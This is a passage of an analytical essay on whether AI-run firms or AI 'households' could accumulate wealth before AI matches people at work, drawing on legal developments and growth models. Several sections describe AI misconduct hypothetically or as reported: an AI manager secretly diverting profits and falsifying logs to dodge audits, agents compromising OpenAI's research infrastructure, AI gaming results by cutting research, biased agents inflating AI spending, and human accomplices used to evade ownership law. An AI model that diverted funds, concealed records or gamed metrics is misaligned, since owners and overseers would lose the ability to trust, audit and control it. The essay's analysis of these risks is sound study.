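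Luck alone can concentrate wealth, even if no firm has a lasting advantage, but it does so slowly. If 1,000 firms started out equal and each one's annual growth varied at random with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the ten largest would hold about 9% of their combined wealth after 25 years and about 37% after a century. A conglomerate's growth would vary less than this as it spread into more industries, because good years in some would offset bad years in others.

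Buying rivals makes a firm bigger without necessarily making its owners richer. If a conglomerate worth $3 trillion buys a rival worth $1 trillion and pays in its own shares, the original owners hold three-quarters of a $4 trillion company, so their stake is still worth $3 trillion. They gain only if the two businesses are worth more together than apart, and the rival's owners will demand part of that gain. But the AI that runs the conglomerate now controls a third more assets. One AI could therefore end up managing a large part of the economy while ownership stayed spread across millions of people.

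Copying removes some of the work of coordination, but AI-run work still needs a lot of human attention. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A conglomerate of such agents would need more people as it grew, much like an ordinary one. The argument from copying is stronger after AI reaches parity in management, but that is too late to count against the management version of the smallness claim.

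Competition law would slow the process, though perhaps not by enough. Regulators can block a merger before it happens, but they find it harder to deal with a firm that has grown by itself. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024, and in September 2025 failed to persuade the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In five years, about as long as that case took, a firm that grew 30 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would more than quadruple its wealth relative to theirs.

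Cheap open-weight models make it harder for a firm to dominate its market by having better AI. But they don't provide factories, customers or a company's own data, so they protect competition better in software and office services than in chip-making. A few very large firms in the industries that need the most capital seem more likely than a single owner of everything.

### Growth from nothing and handover compared

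The two routes call for different skills, and they could move at very different speeds.

| | Growing from nothing | Taking over a large company |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do well | Find a product and customers before the money runs out | Manage an existing business about as well as the people it replaces |
| Who makes up for its missing skills | Whoever it can afford to hire | Staff who already work there |
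| Who must agree | An owner with a small stake, or nobody | The controlling owners, and often lenders |
| Time to control $100 billion | 29 years, if $100,000 grows by 60% a year | Perhaps a few years, in stages |

Today's AI is better suited to the second route in one respect, because agents have done better when they already had customers than when they had to find them. But the owners of a large firm are risking billions rather than thousands, so they will want much better evidence that AI can manage it. Even at Skyfall's small businesses, a person still approves Steve-001's most important decisions.

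Coding suggests how fast a handover could go once AI is good enough. Anthropic says that before it launched its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. Nineteen months later, Claude wrote over 90%. If management followed the same course, a company could go from human-run to AI-run in less than two years, and many companies could do so at once, since they can all rent the same AI.

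Management will probably take longer to hand over to AI than programming, because its results are harder to check. A programmer can test new code in minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a decision to enter a new market was right. An AI could appear to do well for several quarters by cutting research or maintenance, and the company's owners might learn only later that it had damaged the company. Careful owners would also want to see how the AI handles a recession, so they may have to wait for one.

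Handover is also easier to reverse than growth from nothing, at least at first. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It could do this because its staff still understood the systems and could reorganise them. A retailer that had dismissed its buyers and planners years earlier could still decide to remove its AI, but it might have nobody left who knew how to run the shops.

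## Who keeps the profit

An AI can run a firm well and keep none of the profit, because the profit belongs to the firm's owner and an AI cannot legally own a firm. To build up wealth, an AI needs a change in the law, a way around it, or control over someone else's money.

### What the law allows

Courts recognise only human beings and legal entities, such as companies, as owners. No country appears to let an AI own property in its own name. If an AI's web shop made $1 million and nobody had registered as the shop's owner, a court would probably give the money to the person who set up the AI, or to the state.

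Some US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee has since done the same. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. A Kentucky legislator is introducing a bill that would deny AI personhood and also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

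These laws mostly confirm what courts would have decided anyway, and they don't affect AI-run firms that have human owners. An Ohio bill would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Fox News describes a similar bill in Missouri. Owners could comply by naming a person as manager and letting the AI keep running the business, which would make AI-run firms harder to count.

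The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and objects that they permanently settle the question of AI personhood. "Permanently" seems too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes.

### Ways around the law

Most of the proposed workarounds use a limited liability company (LLC), which, unlike a corporation, doesn't need a board of human directors. A person could found an LLC, sign an agreement that leaves every decision to an AI, and then resign as its only member, the LLC's equivalent of a shareholder. The company would still own its property but would have no owner itself. A legal scholar argued in 2014 that many states' laws allow this. But many of those laws also dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and it is unclear whether the founder's agreement can override that. No court seems to have ruled on such a company.

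An agent called Manfred has come closest in practice. According to *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, it obtained an employer identification number, which the US tax authority issues to businesses, for an LLC with a single controller. Claw Times's claim that the LLC belongs to the agent is doubtful. The application form asks for a "responsible party", and since 2019 the tax authority has required this to be an individual with a taxpayer number. Manfred's form therefore probably names a person, who would have a much better claim to the money in court. Manfred also runs on someone else's computers, as BlockEden.xyz points out.

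Delaware is considering a new kind of entity for AIs to run, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in June that a state committee had drafted a law to let businesses try it under temporarily relaxed rules. At the AI agent's direction, an AIC could own and sell property, take on debts, and sue or be sued in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. In return, the member would get some protection from the company's liabilities.

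The draft would also make a contract binding only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority, according to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* by The Innovation Attorney. Norm Ai, which helped draft the law, sells AI for legal compliance, so it could profit from this rule.

The AIC remains untested. On October 26, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), and state legislators will probably not see a bill until 2027.

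If the law passes, it will make AI-run firms easier to set up, but it won't create AI households, because the member owns the company and is entitled to the profit. The member can be an organisation, though, which might leave a gap. If the final text let two AICs be each other's only member, no person would have a claim to the profit of either.

**Trusts** have a similar weakness, because an AI can legally be neither the trustee, who holds the property, nor the beneficiary, for whom it is held. Trusts can sometimes serve a purpose instead of a person, though. American states let people leave money for the care of a pet, with a human trustee to spend it. Someone could try to fund an AI's computing in the same way, but a judge might limit the amount. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, a judge cut it to $2 million.

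**Cryptocurrency wallets** don't need a legal owner. Whoever has the secret key can spend the money, and a program can generate a key without showing identification. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents keep their keys in secure hardware that even the machine's owner can't read, earn cryptocurrency, and spend it on rented chips. Agents could also trade without courts. The buyer's agent would deposit its payment with a program that released the money once the seller's agent proved it had done the work.

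Xu writes that every agent so far depends on a person who holds its keys, bank account or legal identity. Even an agent that held its own keys would have trouble investing its money, because a crypto wallet can't hold the deed to a factory and stockbrokers check their customers' identities. An AI household would therefore need a person's help more to hold an index fund than to trade cryptocurrency.

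The most practical workaround may be a human accomplice who owns the shares on paper and, for a fee, votes and sells them as the AI asks. But the accomplice could keep everything, and the AI couldn't sue. That risk grows with the fortune, so an AI would do better to spread its money among many people, each of whom would gain more from years of fees than from one theft.

### Should AIs have economic rights?

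The main argument for giving AIs a legal identity is that somebody has to pay when they do harm. In a Fortune commentary (2026), Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay, argue that a ban on autonomous AI businesses would fail, and that a legal form at least gives victims something to sue. They point out that the modern corporation was also controversial at first.

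Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold agents accountable. The government could require every agent to have a registered human or company that answers for all its actions. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an agent given an instruction as general as "make $1 million" could do many things that nobody can foresee. Alternatively, the law could make the agent itself a legal person, with assets that a court can seize.

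That second approach would legally require AIs to accumulate money, which is awkward for anyone worried about AI wealth. An agent that might do $10 million of damage would need about $10 million to be properly accountable. With compulsory insurance, which Xu also discusses, it would need much less. If the chance of the $10 million accident were one in 1,000 each year, the cover would cost around $10,000 a year plus the insurer's margin.

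Zvi mentions a proposal to give AIs property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system, and accepts that AIs would find it hard to do business without such rights. An AI that cares about its savings has something to lose by breaking the law. But a richer AI would also have more to spend on evading the law or changing it.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against giving AIs rights. They doubt that current AI systems are conscious, and argue that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind to justify rights like those of people. They also reject rights like those of companies, which don't depend on consciousness. They think nearly any right leads down a slippery slope to AIs disempowering people, and single out corporations made up only of machines as a particular concern. They want natural persons to control all AI systems, and AIs' decisions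 to be readable in court so that nobody can use them to avoid responsibility.

Whether giving AIs legal rights is a slippery slope depends on which right comes first. The right to keep profit gives an AI money to invest, which compounds if the AI earns good returns, while the right to be sued does not. A law could let an AI be sued without letting it keep profit, as Delaware's draft does by keeping a member who owns the company.

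### Control without ownership

An AI manager can gain from a firm without owning any of it, by collecting agency rents that the owners don't notice or can't prevent.

Korinek has suggested that technology companies with weak shareholders already resemble artificially intelligent agents. Alphabet, for example, went public in 2004 and paid no dividend until 2024, and its founders have kept a majority of the votes. Most of its shareholders have little say over what the company earns, spends and saves. The comparison is limited because people still make the decisions. The shareholders also became much richer, since they could sell their shares at prices that reflected the reinvested profit. If an AI manager hid money from the owners, they could not benefit in this way, because the share price would not reflect the hidden money.

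Agency rents matter for the smallness claim because an AI can collect them even if it starts with no capital. Suppose a firm has $100 million of capital and earns 10% a year. Its AI manager secretly diverts a tenth of the profit and invests it at the same return, while the owners spend half of the profit they receive. The AI would control about 12% of the combined capital after ten years and half after 34 years. If it diverted only a hundredth, it would take about 78 years to reach half.

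The AI would also have to avoid getting caught. If an audit had a 10% chance each year of finding the hidden money, the AI's chance of keeping it for 34 years would be about 3%. Delaware's draft would require each AIC to log its actions, but an agent might be able to falsify its own records, a danger Hadfield and Koh raise about record-keeping in general. A log kept by someone else would be a better safeguard.

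An AI manager could take some of a firm's profit even if it managed worse than a person. If a human manager costs $150,000 a year and an AI costs $10,000 but loses the firm $100,000 through mistakes, the owners are still better off with the AI as long as it diverts less than $40,000. As AI managers improve, they can take more before the owners would prefer a person. Competition between AIs should push that amount back down, but only if owners can tell which models take less and switch to them.

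### Machines that favour machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), the same problem of telling machines apart leads to disaster for people, even though people own everything and can switch off any machine. This happens in the model even if the AIs don't want anything.

A machine consists of one unit of hardware and the software that runs it. A firm buys a machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The total supply of electricity is fixed. The software uses the first h units of output to make new machines, each with a copy of the same software, and turns the rest into goods for people.

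In the best outcome for people, h is 1, so each machine makes one replacement for itself and people consume the rest of its output. If each machine has enough electricity to make three units of output, people get two. If a copying error then produced a few mutant machines with an h of 1.1, each would make 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of consumer goods. After 50 generations, each mutant would have about 117 descendants, while each normal machine would still have one.

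Whether the market stops them depends on what buyers can see.

1. **Buyers can read the software perfectly.** They can refuse to pay anything for a mutant. A firm that owns one then gets nothing for the extra machines it makes, so it gives the mutant less electricity, and mutants don't spread.
2. **Buyers can see nothing.** Mutants sell for the same price as sound machines and get the same electricity, so they spread. The firm that uses one loses nothing, because it can sell the extra machines to buyers who don't know what they are getting.
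3. **Buyers get an imperfect signal.** They see roughly how many machines the seller's machine has made, with an error of up to a in either direction.

Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the last case. To be as hard as possible on the mutants, they assume that the market destroys all of a mutant's offspring whenever the signal is higher than a sound machine could produce. The number of surviving copies per generation is then

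h × G(1 + a − h)

where G gives the probability that the error is small enough for the mutant to pass. If this number is above 1, the mutant spreads. The table applies the formula to an example in which errors can be as large as 0.1 but small ones are more common (a triangular distribution).

| Machines that one mutant makes | Chance that buyers catch it | Surviving copies per generation |
|---|---|---|
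| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Greedy mutants die out, but slightly greedy ones almost always escape detection. However precise the signal is, some mutation is too small for it to detect, so the good outcome is never stable. The only outcome that no mutant can disrupt is one in which machines make only machines. There are then so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself. Electricity and machines both have a price of zero, and people consume nothing even though they own all the power stations and firms.

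The theorem doesn't cover how long the invasion takes, and in this example it is slow. The mutants that make 1.01 machines double their numbers relative to sound machines only every 140 generations. If buyers could measure ten times as accurately, the most successful mutants would need about 14,000 generations to double. Good monitoring could therefore delay the bad outcome for longer than anyone needs to plan for.

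The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as its size approaches the maximum. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same harsh treatment would stop even slightly greedy mutants, because buyers would catch them often enough.

A more important assumption is that each machine copies its own software and people can't change that software. Today's developers keep a master copy of each model and install it wherever they like, so an error in one data centre doesn't pass to the next. Ely and Szentes give AI training AI as a present-day example of machines making machines, and in that case a bias could pass from one model to the next. They also assume that firms act separately. A government that saw consumption falling could order everyone to scrap the machines and start again, if it still had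 sound software.

The full disaster requires something close to parity in all work, because the model has no human workers. As long as people are needed to build chips and power stations, they will earn wages and spend them on consumer goods, so human consumption can't fall to zero. A milder version could happen much earlier. Suppose companies ask AI agents how much to spend on AI, and some agents recommend 2% more than is worthwhile. If buyers can't detect the bias, and the extra spending goes to making and selling more of the same agents, those agents will gain market share even if they are worse than human managers and rival agents.

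### Output that nobody has checked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a different way for AI to use up resources, which can happen long before AI matches people. They call the exact point of parity economically "moot", because the outcome in their model depends on whether people can afford to check what AI does.

A firm gives a task to an AI agent when this costs less than a worker's wage. It can check the result only if checking fits its budget, and the cost of checking is

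wage × time until the result becomes clear ÷ experience of the people who check

More computing power lowers the cost of agents but not the cost of having people check their work. Automation can even raise that cost, because people gain the experience they need for checking by doing routine work. In the model, if people do half as much routine work and don't make up for it by practising in simulations, their experience eventually falls by half and the cost of checking doubles. Firms could have other AIs do the checking, but these might miss the same errors as the AI that did the work.

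Firms then use some agents without checking them, since they save money now and somebody else may bear the cost of a failure. The resulting drain on the economy is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share that people can afford to check, and τ is how closely the agents' aims match people's, from 0 to 1. The drain reduces the growth of capital:

change in capital = output − human consumption − X − wear and tear

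Suppose output is 100, people consume 75, and wear and tear takes 15. With no drain, the economy adds 10 units of capital a year. If agents do 50 units of work, people check 60% of it, and τ is 0.9, the drain is 2 and the economy adds 8. If people check 20% and τ falls to 0.8, the drain is 8 and the economy adds 2.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured τ for an economy. The formula also subtracts labour from output, which makes sense only if each unit of misdirected work wastes one unit of output. But a faulty report might waste a few cents of electricity, while a faulty bridge design could cost millions.

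As an early example, Catalini and colleagues point to Zillow, a property company that shut down its home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued houses. The model was far below human level in most respects, yet it cost the company a lot of money. Much of that money went to the people who sold their houses to Zillow, so only part of it was wasted.

The drain could shrink the capital that people own while AI households stay poor, in which case the smallness claim would still hold for wealth. Whether it would hold for output is harder to judge. Catalini and colleagues expect measured GDP to boom while the hidden damage builds up, so AI-run firms could account for a growing share of value added through work that later turns out to be worthless.

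In the model, whether the drain is a loss depends on how much weight society gives to AIs' own welfare. If the weight is 0, AI is a parasite that wastes resources people could have used, but if it is 1, AI is a successor and the resources it absorbs are the next generation's consumption.

### Owners or aristocrats

Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital, however capable AI becomes. Owners would then probably keep the surplus. If many equally good AIs compete for work, their pay falls to the cost of upkeep, as it does for the "emancipated but broke" machines in Korinek's model, and the rest goes to whoever owns the scarce inputs. An AI that takes more than its pay is stealing, and a court can order the excess returned.

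On the opposing view, human owners resemble Europe's landed aristocracies. In 1750, aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, so they seemed ideally placed to profit from the Industrial Revolution. Within 200 years, they had lost most of their economic importance, often without confiscation. Land had stopped being the most valuable kind of capital, and the new factories belonged largely to newcomers, who often started with small loans and reinvested their profits.

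Landlords knew how much wheat a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took nearly all of a tenant's surplus, but they didn't know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill's owner kept most of the gain. People who lease chips or lend money to AI-run firms may face the same difficulty if they can't tell which of the firms' plans are valuable.

Even slow transfers of capital to newcomers add up. If 1% of the original owners' remaining share passes to newcomers each year, the original owners have half of their initial share left after 69 years. If half of the remaining share passes to newcomers in each generation, less than 1% of the initial share is left after seven generations.

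The comparison supports a slow decline better than a sudden one. Landowners were still among the richest people in Britain a century after the first cotton mills, and some families that owned land in central London are extremely rich today. Aristocrats also had no index funds through which to invest in the whole economy, although modern funds still miss most start-ups. More importantly, the aristocrats lost wealth and power to other people, who could own property, sign contracts and eventually vote. An AI entrepreneur can't do any of these things, so until the law changes, most of what today's owners lose will go to human founders and to the people who employ AIs.

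Zvi argues that this protection depends entirely on keeping AIs from owning capital. Once AIs can do everything, the AIs told to seek the best returns will get them. If those AIs are allowed to own what they earn, they will end up with nearly all the capital, even if everyone respects human property. Zvi doubts that people could enforce a ban on AI ownership for long. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who mocks the idea that superintelligent AIs would treat human property rights as "inviolable laws of physics". Zvi also quotes Oliver Habryka, who points out that property rights have often failed to survive much smaller upheavals.

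The claim about returns is wrong, at least on average, for the period before AI matches people at management. Given how AI founders and stock-pickers have done so far, an AI household with full property rights today would probably earn less than a human one unless it bought an index fund. Areas such as fast trading, where software already beats people, could be exceptions, but competition limits how much money can be invested in them profitably.

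The doubts about enforcement are also much weaker before AI matches people at all work. An AI that ignored a court order would still need people to repair its servers, supply its electricity and accept its money, and the authorities could put pressure on those people. The aristocrats' ignorance of the new industries is a more immediate problem, because an owner who can't follow what an AI-run firm is doing loses some control over it, even if the AI is no better than people at anything else.

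Property rights for AIs might therefore look harmless when a legislature grants them. AIs would own almost nothing and earn poor returns, so people would give up very little at first. But the same rights would still apply once AIs had become better investors than people, and by then AIs would have money to spend on keeping those rights.

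## What growth models say about AI's economic weight before parity

How long AIs continue to own almost nothing depends partly on how much of the economy's work they do and how much that work earns. Economists have built several growth models that address these questions, but none includes an AI-run firm or an AI household. The models divide output between people and machines, or between labour and capital, and don't distinguish a machine used as a tool in a human-run office from one that runs a company.

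The machines' share of world income still gives a rough ceiling on the income of AIs that live by selling their own work. If machines earn 5% of world income, these AIs can't earn more than that, and they will earn much less if most of the machines are tools. The ceiling doesn't hold for AI-run firms that employ many people, because their value added includes those people's wages. If the owners of a large retailer put an AI in charge, AI-run firms would account for billions more in GDP, while the machines' share stayed the same.

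### Hanson's model

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, starts with the formula

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, A is the general level of technology, and L is labour, which either people or intelligent machines can supply. Hanson sets labour's share of output at 25%, other capital's at 50% and computers' at 2%. The shares add up to less than 100% because Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so that doubling every input less than doubles output. The population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. The economy then grows at

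growth = (1% + 1.5% × people's share + 34.7% × machines' share) ÷ (0.5 − machines' share)

At first, people earn 25% of output for their work and machines earn 2%, which gives growth of 4.3% a year. Once intelligent machines do nearly all the labour, the machines' share is 27% and growth is 45% a year. Cheaper computers then lower the cost of labour as well as computing, and the economy can build as many new workers as it needs.

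In this version, the machines' share of output starts growing rapidly on a single day, when intelligent machines become as cheap as human labour. Before then, investors build none, so machines stay at 2% of output. Afterwards, the total supply of labour doubles about every ten months. In less than a year, machines do as much of the labour as people and earn more than 14% of output. This result is not strong evidence for the smallness claim, because it follows from Hanson's assumption that a machine is either too expensive for every human job or cheap enough for all of them.

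In Hanson's second version, people are better than machines by a different factor in each type of job. Machines first take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, then take over more as computers get cheaper. The table applies the earlier numbers to this version but leaves out two terms that slow growth early in the process and speed it up late.

| Job types that machines do | Machines' share of output | Growth per year |
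|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2% | 4% |
| 25% | 7% | 8% |
| 50% | 14% | 16% |
| 75% | 20% | 27% |
| 100% | 27% | 45% |

The machines' share now rises steadily and is already large when people still do half the job types. As in Korinek's model, machines also take jobs that people do better, because the machines are cheap.

Automation can raise wages for a long time and then cut them quickly, because wages depend on output per person multiplied by the fraction of jobs left to people. When machines go from doing 7% of job types to 25%, people lose about a fifth of their jobs, and output per person has to grow by just under a quarter to keep wages from falling. When machines go from 75% to 90%, people lose three-fifths of their remaining jobs, and output per person has to grow 2.5-fold.

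The change could still be fast. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is only three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters in four years, with output per person growing by 22% a year. By the end, there would be 27 times as many machines per person, and wages would be about a quarter lower.

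Customers who insist on human service would slow growth only moderately. If such jobs kept a fifth of labour's original share, the economy would grow by about 31% a year instead of 45%. Hanson also tried letting technology improve with experience, but those results are weak evidence about the real economy because they depend so heavily on a small change in one number. Moving less than 4% of human labour's share to machines cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

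Hanson's paper cites an earlier projection of historical trends, whose median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened. At 2025's growth rate, about 6% in dollar terms, doubling would take about 12 years.

### Labour stops being scarce

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) split work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when the threshold passes the hardest task that people do, so AGI here means parity in all work.

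Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which makes the tasks complements. If Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, output is then

Y = A ÷ (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L)

The formula holds until capital is spread so thinly that a machine is worth as much as a worker. With K units of capital per worker, this happens when Φ reaches K/(1+K). Workers then compete directly with machines, even though only workers can do some tasks, and their wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. The table uses the paper's starting values, including 4.6 units of capital per worker, and holds capital fixed.

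| Tasks machines can do | Output | Capital's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 1.00 | 34% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 54% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 1.31 | 78% | 0.44 |
| 82% or more | 1.31 | 82% | 0.36 |

Capital takes more than four-fifths of income while nearly a fifth of the tasks are still beyond machines. This result is the clearest counterexample among these models to the bolder claim that AI stays negligible until it matches people in all work. But capital includes factories and lorries as well as AI, so AI's share is at most the increase from the initial 34%.

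People would respond to high returns by building more capital, which makes labour scarce again. With 20 units per worker, machines would have to be able to do 95% of tasks before wages reached the floor. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and saving, and simulate four versions:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising.
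- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. The economy ends up growing by 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation with a long tail.** Wages collapse, but recover from about the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make the remaining human tasks valuable again.

In the last case, capital's share of income could rise sharply and then fall back without AI ever reaching parity. Someone who saw only the first few years might wrongly conclude that AGI was close.

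Scarce raw materials change the first case. If a fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even at the business-as-usual pace. The economy eventually stagnates because it can't accumulate enough capital to keep up with automation.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also treat tasks as complements but find a much smaller effect. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

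The reason is that machines also got better at the tasks they already did. When tasks are complements, doing one of them more cheaply reduces the share of spending that goes to it. Automating new tasks therefore raises capital's share while improving at old ones lowers it, and in the past the two effects nearly cancelled out. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines don't improve at tasks they already do, which helps explain why capital's share rises so steeply in the table above.

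Computers show the same pattern. Jones's 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, chart information technology's share of US output, which has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since the 1980s, while the number of transistors a typical person carries has grown enormously. If AI follows computers, its share of world income could stay small even if it does a large part of the world's work.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI did all cognitive work, worth a third of GDP, in unlimited amounts. According to a January 2026 draft of the paper, output would rise by only 50% with an elasticity of 0.5. AI's share of income would fall to zero, since nobody pays for something unlimited, and that income would go to whoever did the remaining tasks.

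Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, using an elasticity of 0.3. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business so far, and growth is only 2.5% a year in 2075. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the baseline version of both futures, machines take over nearly every task, but capital's share settles at about 37%.

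These numbers are less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their estimate of the increase in output by 2060 from faster automation, if AI continues past trends, fell from 19% in the January draft to 13% in March.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, objects that the historical pace of automation is a poor guide now that AI can learn many tasks at once. It predicts that robots will match people at general labour by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. If no essential task needs people, the low elasticity no longer protects labour's share. Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with this, since its growth explodes once machines can do everything. The disagreement is over when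 machines will reach that point, which depends mostly on robots.

### The last bottlenecks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, is work that the economy can't keep growing without. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow while the amount of it stays fixed. Restrepo concludes that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work because replacing them isn't worth the computing power.

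Restrepo lists decision-making as a possible bottleneck. If it is one, habit alone won't keep people running firms forever. But computers that make the decisions might still work for human owners, and the model doesn't distinguish running a firm from owning it.

In the limit, output becomes the sum of what computers produce and what people produce, with people's skills valued at the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Labour's share can then be no larger than

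human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing)

Restrepo gives no path for this share, but his figures allow a rough calculation. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Even on the lower estimate for the brain, eight billion people have about 80,000 times the computing power of those machines. If machine computing power doubled every year, it would take about 16 years to match that.

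Estimates based on the brain's computing power may greatly overstate the cost of replacing people with AI. Epoch AI's figures imply that the computing hardware produced in two years could run enough agents to work as many hours as roughly 4% to 20% of the world's workforce, although working those hours is easier than doing everything those people do.

How the economy approaches the limit depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, machines take over work gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, and their share of income should grow gradually too. If computing power is plentiful but knowledge of how to automate tasks is scarce, each discovery causes a jump, and people who do the last essential tasks earn a large premium until machines can do them. In that case, AI's share of income could stay modest until very late and then rise to most of the total.

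### Three years from 20% to 100%

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, examines how quickly AI could go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks to readily doing all of them. The report weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, and counts a task as one AI could readily do if companies could profitably put AI to work on it within a year by making it a priority. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms.

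According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, that transition takes about three years in the model. Investors invest heavily once they see what AI can do, and AI speeds up its own development. If each tenfold increase in effective compute automated the same number of tasks, AI would take over another fifth of cognitive work every nine months.

Three years leaves little time for compounding. An AI household whose wealth grew 30 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's would increase its relative size only 2.5-fold in that time. At 100 points, the increase would be 20-fold, but a household that started with $1 billion would still have a tiny share of world wealth. Large AI-run firms would therefore have to come mainly from owners handing existing companies over to AI.

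Physical capital limits how much of this shows up in output. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes that if cognitive labour became unlimited while machines, buildings and technology stayed the same, GDP would rise only about fourfold. The report also predicts that economic effects will lag behind AI's abilities, so when AI reaches parity in cognitive work, its share of GDP could be well below its share of tasks.

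### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios for the years to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. It multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by how often people use AI for those tasks. AI does some of that work alone and the rest with a person. Other models by Korinek and Jones give different results.

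| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share that AI does alone | about 1% | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The share of work that AI does alone is the better upper limit for AI-run firms that hire nobody. That share is about 1% today, much larger than the share AI-run firms have reached, because nearly all of this work takes place in human-run businesses.

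In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages for other work, such as construction, are 34% higher than they would otherwise have been, because physical tasks have become the bottleneck. AI's economic weight is clearly not negligible, even though AI is still far from matching humans across all work.

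The framework leaves out advances in robotics, so the extreme scenario could understate AI's effect. All three scenarios could overstate output because the framework also leaves out weak demand. The 14% starting point is uncertain too, since it comes from people's use of Claude, with work that people and Claude did together counted at half.

That measure reaches 22% for cognitive occupations alone. But AI probably can't yet readily do a fifth of cognitive work in Davidson's sense, because people use it for only some instances of these tasks and often check or finish its work. If the 22% did count as Davidson's 20%, his three-year period would have started in late 2025, when Anthropic collected the data.

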